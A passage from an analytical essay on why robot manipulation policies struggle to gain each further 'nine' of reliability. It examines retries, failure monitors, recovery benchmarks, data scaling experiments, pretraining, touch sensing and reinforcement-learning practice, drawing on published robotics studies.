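|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 99% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Retrying greatly improves success on long jobs, but the gain can't be repeated. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 35% of the time. In this example, unlimited retries at every step raise that to 85%. They cut each step's error rate by a factor of about six, which is less than the tenfold cut needed to add a nine to its reliability. To gain the next nine, engineers have to make the first try more reliable, or make the robot better at both noticing failures and avoiding damage.

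The calculation also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose half of the failures come from the 5% of objects that the robot cannot grasp at all, perhaps because they are transparent or too slippery. The average failure rate per try is still 10%, but unlimited retries now leave 5.8% of jobs undone instead of 1.6%. Retries fix accidental failures but not systematic ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors comes from the long tail.

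*Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (Sanders, Danielczuk and colleagues, 2020) studies objects that cause such runs of failures. When a grasp fails and nothing in the bin moves, the camera image stays the same, so a policy that uses only the current image chooses the same bad grasp again. The researchers gave the robot a memory of its failed grasps so that it would try a different one. In physical tests on heaps of 12 such objects, the best version made 107% more successful picks per hour than the policy without memory. The gain on ordinary household objects would be smaller, because the team chose objects prone to repeated failure. Picks per hour also don't measure how many objects the robot never manages to lift.

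### Noticing a failure

The 90% in the example is an assumption, and failures can be hard to notice. An image of a cup on a table is expected before a grasp, but the same image after the robot has tried to lift the cup means the grasp failed. A monitor therefore needs information about what the robot was trying to do.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, built such a monitor from two networks. The first predicts what the camera should show next, given the movements the policy has planned. The second uses the sequence of predictions to score how likely the run is to fail. It was trained on recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures, without the moment of failure marked. The alarm threshold varies over the course of a run, and the researchers set it using successful runs kept out of training.

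They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitor reached 0.94 on simulated tabletop tasks lasting about 250 steps, 0.80 on tasks of about 1,500 steps and 0.78 on household tasks of about 8,600 steps. The household tasks also require the robot to drive around, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. The researchers picked the alarm setting that gave the best balanced accuracy, so all three figures are somewhat optimistic. The best rival method reached 0.64 on the household tasks.

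A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 becomes less useful as the robot gets more reliable, because it raises more false alarms for every failure it catches. Suppose it flags 78% of failed runs and wrongly flags 22% of successful ones, which is one of many combinations that give 0.78. It then raises about 2.5 false alarms per caught failure when the robot succeeds 90% of the time, about 28 at 99% success, and about 280 at 99.9%. Raising the threshold for flagging a run reduces false alarms but misses more failures. A false alarm may also lead the robot to undo or repeat a step that was already finished, or to call a person unnecessarily.

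The monitor also worked on real robot arms. Across four policies, it scored a random failed run higher than a random successful one 79% to 93% of the time. But a monitor trained on one policy didn't always work on another. When trained on runs of the policy π0.5 and tested on an older policy called ACT, it reached 94% on the same measure. When trained on ACT and tested on π0.5, it reached only 56%, close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. Told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it may miss the lion, take the banana and come back for the lion. A monitor trained only on ACT may classify that recovery as a failure.

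The guarantee on false alarms also holds only if the robot works in conditions similar to those in which the researchers set the threshold. Agia's method needs no recorded failures because it checks whether a policy's successive plans contradict each other and whether the task is progressing. That removes one obstacle to monitoring robots in unfamiliar homes, where nobody has recorded failures yet.

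### Recovering from a failure

Unlike in the retry calculation, a noticed and reversible failure often doesn't put the robot back where it started. A failed grasp may knock the carton over, and a carton lying on its side needs a different grasp.

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well policies cope with such situations. The team ran several policies on 130 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best policies succeed nearly every time, and collected 2,178 states in which a run had gone wrong but the task was still possible. A vision-language model located the failures in the videos and sorted them by what the robot had to do next, and people checked samples of its output. The team then started six policies from those states, with ten runs per state and objects shifted by up to two centimetres.

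The policy with the highest standard score, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks but only about a fifth of the recovery tasks. (The text gives 20.8%, while the paper's results for the four groups of tasks average 23.0%.) Averaged over all six policies and the four groups, success depended strongly on the kind of repair:

| What the robot has to do after the failure | Average success |
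|---|---|
| Repeat the same action | 33% |
| Adapt the action to an object that has moved slightly | 22% |
| Restore the object first, such as a displaced bowl | 14% |
| Remove an obstacle that the failure created | 3% |

Two of the policies have identical scores in 7 of the 16 categories behind these averages. This is surprising for separately trained networks, so the exact values may not be reliable, but the decline down the table is too large to depend on them.

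If robots repaired only one failure in five, a single recovery attempt would cut a 10% error rate to 8%, not to 2.3%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the collection by definition excludes slips that a policy overcomes by carrying on. The researchers also deliberately started half of the runs with the gripper closed, which is unusual. The policies had learned from successful demonstrations and had not been taught to make repairs.

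The robots' behaviour fits the theory of drift. After missing a bowl, one robot carried its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. Others approached a fallen juice carton as though it were still upright. When the researchers restarted one failed run from states saved at regular intervals, the policy could finish the task from the first two states, which came before the failure, but from none of the later ones. Across all policies, average success on the largest group of tasks fell from 26.2% before the failure to 0.3% after it.

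The obvious remedy, in the spirit of DAgger, is to add demonstrations of recovery. Four people recorded 3,184 of them, starting from 413 failures, and the team retrained two policies on a mixture of old and new data. OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose to 25.4%, but its success on ordinary tasks slipped from 97.1% to 96.6%. For GR00T N1.5, recovery rose from 17.8% to 21.2% and ordinary success from 86.5% to 87.2%. The retraining used different settings from the original training, so changes of half a point can't be confidently attributed to the new demonstrations. The demonstrations did not noticeably reduce failures in ordinary runs. It may have contributed that most of the 413 failures came from other policies, whereas DAgger collects corrections in situations reached by the policy being trained.

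Recovery got worse as the number of movements a policy carried out between camera checks rose from 4 to 32. But in the theory of continuous actions, committing to several movements at once protects against drift. A designer who wants both benefits has to find a middle setting or let the robot break off a sequence when something goes wrong. Giving the policies images from earlier in the run helped recovery a little, much as memory helped the bin-picking robot.

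Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the failures that remain when a robot notices its errors and keeps trying. In *RoboHarness-RL*, they trained a vision-language model to control a simulated arm by calling tools, such as one that proposes grasps and one that checks whether the task is complete. The model first learned to copy demonstrations by a stronger model, then trained by reinforcement learning. On LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO with altered goals and object positions, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 57.8% to 73.3% of 800 runs. It also improved the model's response to errors. In 428 pairs of runs where the versions before and after reinforcement learning both received a message that an action had failed, the later version completed 57.5% of the tasks and the earlier one 42.5%.

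A record of past failures also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues removed that record and the summaries of older actions, leaving only the most recent steps, success on part of LIBERO-Pro fell from 75.4% to 41.7%. On RoboTwin 2.0, their other set of tasks, it fell only from 44.0% to 42.0%. The model had trained with the full memory, so it may have come to depend on it.

The team sorted the failed LIBERO-Pro runs by how far the robot had got.

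| Furthest stage reached | Failures before practice | Failures after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Never closed the gripper | 20 | 2 |
| Closed it but held nothing | 20 | 18 |
| Held an object but never placed it | 38 | 6 |
| Placed an object, but the task was not complete | 260 | 188 |
| Total | 338 | 214 |

Practice removed two thirds of the failures at the earlier stages but only 28% of those at the last stage, which now make up 88% of all failures. According to Li and colleagues, most of the remaining failures end with the object near the required position but not in it. No run ended with a false claim of success. On the 183 starting states where both versions failed, the practised model made more attempts to pick up and place an object, 3.2 per run compared with 2.4 before practice. These results come from one training run in simulation, where checking the result is much easier than in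 a kitchen. Even with that advantage, noticing the failure and trying again did not make the placement precise enough.

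## Experiments that add training data

The rare-case model predicts how errors should fall as data grows. Checking this on real robots requires training the same policy many times on different amounts of data and testing each version with objects and places that were not in its training data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports such an experiment, with over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 runs on real robots. The network has about 400 million parameters, which is small compared with the 7-billion-parameter robot models of 2025, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

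### New places or more demonstrations

Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped water bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. People used a hand-held gripper to record about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. The researchers trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places, using varying shares of the demonstrations. They tested each policy 40 times, in eight new places with new objects. Testers who did not know which policy was running gave each step up to three points, and the researchers scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1.

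Variety in the demonstrations mattered much more than their number. With about 450 demonstrations, the mouse policy scored 0.39 when they came from 4 places and 0.85 when they came from 32. For pouring, the scores were 0.59 and 0.77.

More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. In a separate test with 16 places and four objects in each, going from 800 to 6,400 demonstrations changed the pouring score from 0.78 to 0.73 and the mouse score from 0.66 to 0.63. This is the kind of error floor expected from Kelly's argument, and it supports the premise that more data of the same kind mostly repeats what the robot has already learned.

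With about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, the pouring policy succeeded in 34 of 40 runs and the mouse policy in 37. Two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, reached 35 and 36, and four people recorded the data for both in one afternoon. Reaching about 90% success therefore took little data collection, with error rates between 7.5% and 15% across the four tasks. But the failures were unevenly spread. In one of the eight test places, the pouring policy succeeded in only two of five runs, so its average success rate would matter little to someone who lived there.

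### The price of the next nine

Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law in the number of places. From this they predicted that the mouse policy would need 1,191 places to score 0.99, and they left the prediction for others to test.

Fitting the same law to their published scores gives an exponent b of about 0.68 for the mouse and 0.58 for pouring. Each tenfold cut in the shortfall therefore takes about 29 times as many places for the mouse and 53 times as many for pouring. In the rare-case model, these exponents correspond to s of about 3.2 and 2.4, in the middle of the range considered earlier. At that afternoon's pace, four people would need about 19 afternoons to cover 1,191 places for one task. Another tenfold cut would take them about 540 afternoons, if they could find 35,000 different places.

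These numbers are fragile. The fit changes a great deal if it uses only the three largest training sets:

| Task | Training sets used in the fit | Exponent b | Places per tenfold cut | Places for a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | all six | 0.68 | 29 times as many | 1,191 |
| Mouse | 8, 16 and 32 places | 1.24 | 6 times as many | 175 |
| Pouring | all six | 0.58 | 53 times as many | 3,200 |
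| Pouring | 8, 16 and 32 places | 0.79 | 18 times as many | 800 |

The later points suggest faster progress, perhaps because a policy trained in one or two places scores close to zero, so its shortfall is already near the maximum. An exponent of 1.24 is also higher than the rare-case model can produce with an endless list of situations. The list may be finite, because computer mice may differ from one another in a limited number of ways. The high exponent may also be noise, since the mouse policy trained in 32 places lost 19 of 240 possible points, and a few more errors would have flattened the curve noticeably.

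An error floor would have the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues accept that one probably exists, but they think six data points are too few to estimate it. If the shortfall levelled off at 0.02, the score would never reach 0.99, however many places were added.

Even a policy that scored 0.99 on the mouse task could fail in up to 6% of runs, because a failed run can lose as little as one point out of six. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that errors fall as a power law, or something like it, over the first nine (up to 90%), but it doesn't establish how much more data the second nine (99%) would take.

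### Rare tasks with few demonstrations

Lin and colleagues used the same number of demonstrations from every place. Naturally collected data is more uneven, like the long-tailed training set of Zhu and colleagues. That set has 154 demonstrations, compared with 435 in their full set.

The worst affected task was putting a bowl on top of a cabinet. The policy trained on all 47 demonstrations succeeded in 52% of 90 runs, while the policy trained on 8 never succeeded. With 8 demonstrations, the arm did not get close to the bowl in 84 of the 90 runs, compared with 9 runs with all 47.

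Failures during the approach rose from 13% to 44% of runs, averaged over the seven rare tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data mainly makes the policy worse at locating objects relative to the gripper.

The number of encounters with a situation, which is all that matters in the rare-case model, was a poor predictor of success here. With 9 demonstrations instead of 39, success at pushing a plate to the front of the stove fell only from 29% to 26%. With 11 demonstrations instead of 47, success at putting a can of soup in a basket fell from 69% to 14%. Training on common tasks apparently helps some rare tasks a lot and others hardly at all.

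Zhu and colleagues recover part of the loss by pasting rare objects into recorded approaches from common tasks. With six of these artificial approaches per task, average success rose from 26.5% to 36.1%, compared with 52% for the full set. With nine per task, it reached only 32.0%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that too many recordings that stop at the object skew the training data. The gain also depended on rewriting the instructions so that "approach the bowl" became a separate stage. Without that change, average success with the artificial data was only 26.9%.

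On a real arm, the remedy raised average success from 39% to 54% over six tasks, with 20 runs per task. This useful gain required no additional human demonstrations, but none of these policies has reached 90% success.

### What pretraining saves

The policies in both experiments started from networks that had already learned from other data. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the image-processing part of their network from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Larger pretrained image networks also did better on the same demonstrations, with scores of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 for three sizes. These results fit Patel's suggestion that robots today get much of their perception from pretrained models, but they don't show how much that perception helps in reaching the later nines.

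*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the Toyota team, tests whether pretraining on other robot tasks also helps. It compares policies pretrained on over 500 tasks and then fine-tuned on one with policies trained from scratch on that task. The comparison used 1,800 real runs and many more simulated ones.

The pretrained policies learned new tasks from less data. On five difficult simulated tasks, they needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to perform as well as the policies trained from scratch. On a real robot that had to set a breakfast table, the policy trained from scratch on all the demonstrations never completed the task, while a pretrained policy tuned on 15% of those demonstrations did significantly better.

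Pretraining also helped more when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the pretraining, the tuned policies were clearly better on 3 under the usual conditions and on 10 under altered ones. This is probably the most encouraging finding for the long-tail argument, because the last errors occur mostly in unfamiliar conditions.

Pretraining and tuning did not improve results on every task. At turning a cup upside down, the pretrained and tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, well below both the policy trained from scratch and the pretrained policy without tuning. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot stayed at its starting position. After the evaluations were complete, the team also found a mistake in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered some of the pretrained results.

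If pretraining cuts the data a policy needs to 30% at every level of performance, the constant c in the power law falls but the exponent b stays the same. With the exponent for pouring, that adds about 0.3 of a nine of reliability. This gain comes only once, and the next nine still takes 53 times as much data as the last. To refute the rising-work version of the argument, pretraining would also have to raise the exponent, and the Toyota experiments weren't designed to measure that.

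The team pretrained on a quarter, a half or all of its own tasks, and then added public robot data. Success rates on these tasks were too low to compare, so the team measured the average share of each task that the robot completed. With only 15% of the demonstrations for the new task, each addition of pretraining data increased that share. The researchers think that less pretraining might suffice when demonstrations are plentiful. If so, pretraining helps most at the beginning of a task's learning curve, whereas the argument about nines concerns the end.

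### Prediction error and task failure

Companies have since collected far more data. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described models trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation, about 160 times as much as Toyota's. The company's figures, which nobody outside it appears to have checked, follow a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, D_c and α are constants, and L is the error in predicting the next movement in recorded data from a given task. Generalist reports that this error fell with more pretraining in all 16 groups of tasks it measured. The smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

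A lower L does not always mean a lower rate of task failure. Lin and colleagues found that the two matched closely in some of their experiments and poorly in others. Tuning their image network with a method that needed less compute gave a lower squared prediction error (0.0049 compared with 0.0060) but a much lower score on the real robot (0.72 compared with 0.90). One reason, according to the theory of drift, is that small errors can grow once the policy is in control.

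Task failures can also fall much faster than prediction errors. Suppose a plug goes in whenever the gripper is within 3 millimetres of the right position, and the gripper's errors follow a bell curve centred on that position. If their standard deviation is 3 millimetres, 32% of attempts fail. Cutting it to 1 millimetre lowers the failure rate to 0.3%, which raises the success rate from 68% to 99.7%.

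But that works only if the same bell curve describes every attempt. If the policy is badly wrong about one object in a thousand, the average prediction error barely rises, yet that object may account for most of the remaining failures. The curve for L can therefore be smooth whether reliability is improving rapidly or not at all.

Generalist's power law describes prediction error, not success rates, but Generalist also tested real robots in blind comparisons and reports that success rates rose with the amount of pretraining. The highest rates, up to 99% "in certain cases", came from combining the full pretraining set with more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

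In April 2026 Generalist announced a successor, GEN-1, and reported a 99% success rate on three tasks, using about one hour of robot data for each.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Between the two models, the average error rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the pretraining data roughly doubled, to over half a million hours. For the extra data alone to explain this drop, the power-law exponent would have to be above 5, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 in the fits to Lin and colleagues' scores. Much of the gain must therefore have come from elsewhere. Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, and describes GEN-1 as a system and not just a model. The results fit Kelly's view that the next nine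 of reliability requires a different kind of work, and are not evidence for a power law in data.

They are also the only results here that may go below a 1% error rate. According to the company, GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the intervention rate is about 0.17% per block, provided the runs were independent and Generalist did not pick the best of several sessions. The same rule gives bounds of 1.5% for the 200 boxes in a row and 3% for the 100 phones. A robot may also fumble and recover several times between interventions.

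All of these are repetitions of one job with one kind of object, so they show that a learned policy can become very reliable in a narrow setting, but not how well it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some would need higher rates to be useful.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a later model can learn a simple, short task from just one example, without retraining. If that worked reliably, rare situations would take much less work to cover. In the rare-case model with s = 2, a robot must learn about 860 new situations to go from 99% to 99.9% success, and demonstrating each one once would take a few days.

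But eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports a 59% success rate after one demonstration, or about 0.4 of a nine. It also notes that the model's weights do not change. The robot doesn't retain the lesson unless someone stores the example and supplies it again, or uses it for further training.

### Whether data without touch is enough

More data can help only if it contains the information the task requires. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of industrial robot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's training data lacks this information. He objects in particular to plans by Figure and Tesla to train humanoid robots on video of people using their hands.

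His reasoning starts from the successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. These systems all learn from data that engineers first put into a suitable form, drawing on long experience of recording sound, pictures and text for people to hear, see or read. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

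In terms of learning curves, this claim implies an error floor, like the one for a robot with only cameras that has to distinguish the two identical jugs. A glass held firmly and a glass about to slip can also look the same, however much video the policy has learned from. The floor would be high for tasks that depend on telling such cases apart and negligible for other tasks.

Brooks's best evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles it into position and takes about four times as long. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, so a robot with only cameras would have less information than she did.

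She did eventually light the match, so the task is possible without fingertip sensation, although the videos show that it took her longer and many more failed attempts. She had also relied on her fingertips all her life, and someone who had learned without that sensation might do better. A reader of the essay brought up a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise an object by feel and pull out the right one.

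The robot experiments provide some evidence against a high error floor. Lin and colleagues' policies used a wrist camera and the position of the gripper, without touch sensors, and succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of runs. Missing touch can therefore explain at most the 7.5% to 15% of runs that failed on these four tasks. One of the tasks was pulling a charger out of a power strip, which requires a firm grip. The demonstrators could feel the charger's resistance through the hand-held gripper, so touch may have shaped the movements that the policy copied, even though nobody recorded it. If GEN-1's robots have no touch sensors, which Generalist doesn't specify, its results would put the floor for box folding and phone packing at around 1% or lower.

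Still, these may be the tasks where touch matters least. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that folding towels and T-shirts requires only one to three centimetres of precision and that the robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth. A robot's success at folding laundry is therefore weak evidence that it could find a key in a coat pocket by touch.

A direct test would train the same policy on growing amounts of data, with and without touch, on tasks such as lighting a match. If Brooks is right, the error rate should level off with cameras alone but keep falling with touch. None of these experiments makes that comparison. His claim is narrower than his essay's title suggests, since he told another reader that he objected only to using ordinary cameras alone, not to other sensors. If camera-only errors did level off, that would be a reason to build better hands, but the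 robot would still have to learn the long tail of unfamiliar objects.

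## Experiments in which robots practise a task

Lin and colleagues' policies did not improve when the number of demonstrations in the same places rose from 800 to 6,400. Practising the task can help much more. In several experiments since 2024, robots that repeatedly attempted one task and were rewarded for success went from failing often to completing 100 or more test runs without a failure, in some cases after an hour or two. These results are the strongest experimental challenge to the claim that each further nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) is harder to achieve than the last.

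### How practice finds errors

The systems differ in detail, but most of them repeat much the same cycle.

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, which usually started from human demonstrations.
2. A person or an automatic classifier scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. When the robot gets stuck or is about to damage something, a person may take over, correct the movement and hand back control.
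4. A second network, the value function, learns from the recorded attempts to predict how well the task is going at each moment. If the prediction drops after a movement, that movement was probably a mistake.
5. The training program adjusts the policy to favour movements that raised the prediction, and the robot tries again.

Training needs a value function because the robot receives a score only at the end of a run. Suppose a plug tilts in the gripper after three seconds and the run fails after ten. The score alone isn't enough to identify which movement was wrong. But if earlier runs with a tilted plug mostly failed, the value function's predicted score drops as soon as the plug tilts, and training changes the movement that caused the tilt.

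*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence applies this cycle to a large robot foundation model. The method, Recap, labels each recorded movement as positive or negative, depending on how the predicted time to success changed over the next second or so. The policy then trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. In use, the policy always receives the positive label, so it can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

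Demonstrations contain few of the policy's own mistakes. When the robot practises, the policy trains on the mistakes it makes, and most often on the most common ones. DAgger has this advantage too, but it can only teach the policy what a person would have done. A robot that practises with a reward can also discover movements that work better than the person's.

### Fast results on narrow tasks

The clearest comparison comes from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, in which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a separate policy for each of twelve tasks with a system called HIL-SERL. For most tasks, a person recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and then corrected the robot with a 3D mouse, often at first and hardly at all by the end. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, including resets and pauses,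 except for a timing belt task that took 6 hours. For comparison, the researchers trained imitation policies on a similar number of attempts and corrections, or on demonstrations alone where corrections were impractical.

| Task | Practice time | Error rate with imitation | Failures after practice | 95% upper bound after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a USB cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 5% | 0 of 100 | 3% |
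| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 54% | 0 of 100 | 3% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 59% | 0 of 100 | 3% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 71% | 0 of 100 | 3% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 98% | 0 of 100 | 3% |
| Assembling an IKEA shelf | 4.75 hours for three policies | 90% | 0 of 10 | 26% |

The other seven tasks, which include the three parts of the shelf assembly, also had no failures in 100 runs each. By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a failure establish only about one and a half nines of reliability for each task. Chance could just barely explain the difference between five failures and none for the USB cable. The twelve tasks together had no failures in 1,200 runs, which puts their average error rate below 0.25% if the runs were independent, although the rate for any single task could be well above that.

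On the pan task, imitation had apparently reached its limit, since the policy succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. An hour of practice then raised the success rate.

The robots still needed human help to learn through practice. In tests on the memory card, the dashboard and the pan, a robot without demonstrations or corrections never learned any of the tasks. A robot given 200 demonstrations but no corrections reached a success rate of 48% on the memory card, 100% on the pan and 0% on the dashboard.

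Luo and colleagues also recorded the gripper's path while the robot learned to insert the memory card. Over time the paths formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. The policy was learning to return to positions from which it usually succeeded, so a small deviation no longer led to a larger one. This helps with both drift and the long tail, because a robot that returns to familiar positions encounters fewer new situations.

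If the memory-card policy failed almost every time at the start, its failure rate halved about every 18 minutes, falling below 3% after 90 minutes of practice. At that pace, another 90 minutes would raise its success rate to 99.9%. Nobody has checked whether the pace holds, though a test would be feasible. At 4.8 seconds each, 3,000 insertions would take four hours, plus time for resets.

*RL-100* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) extended the approach to a wider range of movements, including pouring, folding towels and boxes, unscrewing with a multi-fingered hand, and loading and emptying a juicer. Its policies learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on batches of recorded attempts, and finally while the robot practised for a short period. Average success was 67.8% for the best imitation method and 91.8% after the second stage. After the final stage, the robots completed all 1,000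 test runs across eight tasks.

Those 1,000 runs put the average error rate below about 0.3%. The bounds for single tasks are looser, at 1.2% for the task with 250 runs and about 3% for the other seven, which average just over 100 runs each. The final stage thus cut the average error from 8.2% by a factor of roughly 27 or more, even though Lei and colleagues devoted only a small part of the practice to it. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that each extra nine of reliability takes ten times as much practice as the one before. But they also call this stage the most resource-intensive on real hardware, because of tuning, resets and approvals, so the number of runs is an incomplete measure of the resources it takes.

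### Slower progress with cloth, coffee and shoelaces

The tasks in Amin and colleagues' experiments last longer and involve more variation. The robot had to fold a garment, make a double espresso with a commercial machine or assemble and label a cardboard box, each within a time limit of 200 to 600 seconds. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and mixed laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. The mixed laundry covered eleven kinds of item, but the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult.

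After practice, success rates were above 90% on all the tasks except mixed laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, a first round of 300 attempts raised the policy's success rate above 90%, and a second mostly made it faster. Box assembly improved over two rounds of 960 attempts each, reaching about 90% success for folding and labelling. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time, which a household might not mind.

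In a more controlled test, the team targeted one known mistake. They laid a single orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper says this took no human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much people helped. Even if the 3% error rate had been measured over 300 runs, the true rate could be about 5%.

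Lacing a shoe is harder still, because the robot has to push a soft lace through a hole with millimetre precision. In *GR-RL* (2025), a team at ByteDance improved a two-armed robot's success rate in three steps:

| Training | Success rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all the demonstrations | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Leaving out the demonstrators' mistakes and hesitations | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Adding mirror images of the demonstrations | 72.7% | 27.3% |
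| Practising on the robot | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The first two improvements came from better use of the demonstrations and together halved the error rate. Practice then removed about 40% of the remaining errors, mostly at the threading step. Random changes to a movement hardly ever get the lace through the hole, so the robot seldom finds a better movement by accident. The team instead had the robot vary an internal input to the policy, which produced different movements that still resembled the demonstrations.

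It is not entirely clear what counts as one attempt. The abstract of *GR-RL* describes lacing through several eyelets, but during practice the robot was rewarded for lacing through one. If the 83.3% success rate is also per eyelet, the robot would get through six in a row about a third of the time.

The learning curve in this experiment also shows that practice results can easily mislead. The success rate over the latest 24 attempts rose above 90%, but the policy the team selected for testing scored 83.3%. With only 24 attempts, chance alone typically shifts the average by seven or eight percentage points.

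Halving the failure rate took many more attempts here than in the Berkeley experiments. Amin and colleagues used 737 attempts to roughly halve it for mixed laundry and 843 for espresso. The shoe-lacing robot made 673 attempts before the final round of practice and apparently about 120 during it, which works out at roughly 1,100 per halving. Adding a nine to the success rate means cutting failures tenfold, which takes slightly more than three halvings.

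### Why practice may slow down

As in the rare-case model, a policy that rarely fails has little to learn from. If learning depends on the number of failures, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success, takes ten times as many attempts as the one before, even when the task never changes.

Li and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm by running groups of eight attempts from the same starting state and comparing each attempt's reward with the group average. If all eight succeed, the comparison gives the policy nothing to learn from. At a 90% success rate, about 57% of groups would contain at least one failure, but that share would fall to 8% at 99% success and 0.8% at 99.9%. The method also skips tasks the policy has solved and drops those it repeatedly fails, so that the policy practises tasks it can still learn from.

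This doesn't prove that progress slows in the same way on every practised task. Robots can also learn from successful attempts, for example which movements are faster. If most failures have the same cause, a few examples may be enough to remove them all. That may be why inserting the memory card took so little practice. The card's shape never changes, and the robot can miss the slot in only a limited number of ways.

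Engineers can also make failures more common on purpose. In the orange T-shirt experiment, they started every attempt in a position that often led to a mistake, so the robot spent its practice time on that mistake rather than on the many cases the policy could already handle. But the engineers had to know about the mistake first and be able to reproduce it. They would neither know about nor be able to reproduce a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts, with an object that only one household owns.

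### New objects and rooms

The Berkeley robots passed their tests under nearly the same conditions in which they had practised. For the four motherboard tasks, starting positions varied by 2 to 4 centimetres and by up to 10 degrees. The policies coped when a person moved the motherboard or forced a gripper open, and they often retried on their own, but the researchers give no success rates for these examples. They also acknowledge that they did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

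Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed what robots can do, makes the same point about a Berkeley shelf-assembling robot, apparently this one. The robot handles one type of plank, a person does the screwing, and nobody has shown it assembling other furniture. The review also found no demonstration of ByteDance's robot lacing a shoe it had not practised on.

Later work keeps much of this approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a more efficient way to use human corrections on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects, but each task still starts with 20 successful demonstrations and its own period of practice. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier human-guided methods for learning each task as a single process and for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the robot sees.

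Lei and colleagues measured the effect of changed conditions. Without retraining, their policies succeeded in about 90% of runs when the surroundings or the physical behaviour of the objects changed. The failure rate of about 10% is at least thirty times the average under familiar conditions, which was below 0.3%. The policies succeeded in 86.7% of runs on larger changes to the task after a little further training, and in about 96% when people disturbed the robot. The changed tests were deliberately difficult, so the increase in failures might be smaller in normal use.

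Two more encouraging cases show that practised skills can still work in a new place. The juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure, although it had never practised there. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But the laundry result comes from only one home, so it is limited evidence about how the robot would perform in other unfamiliar homes.

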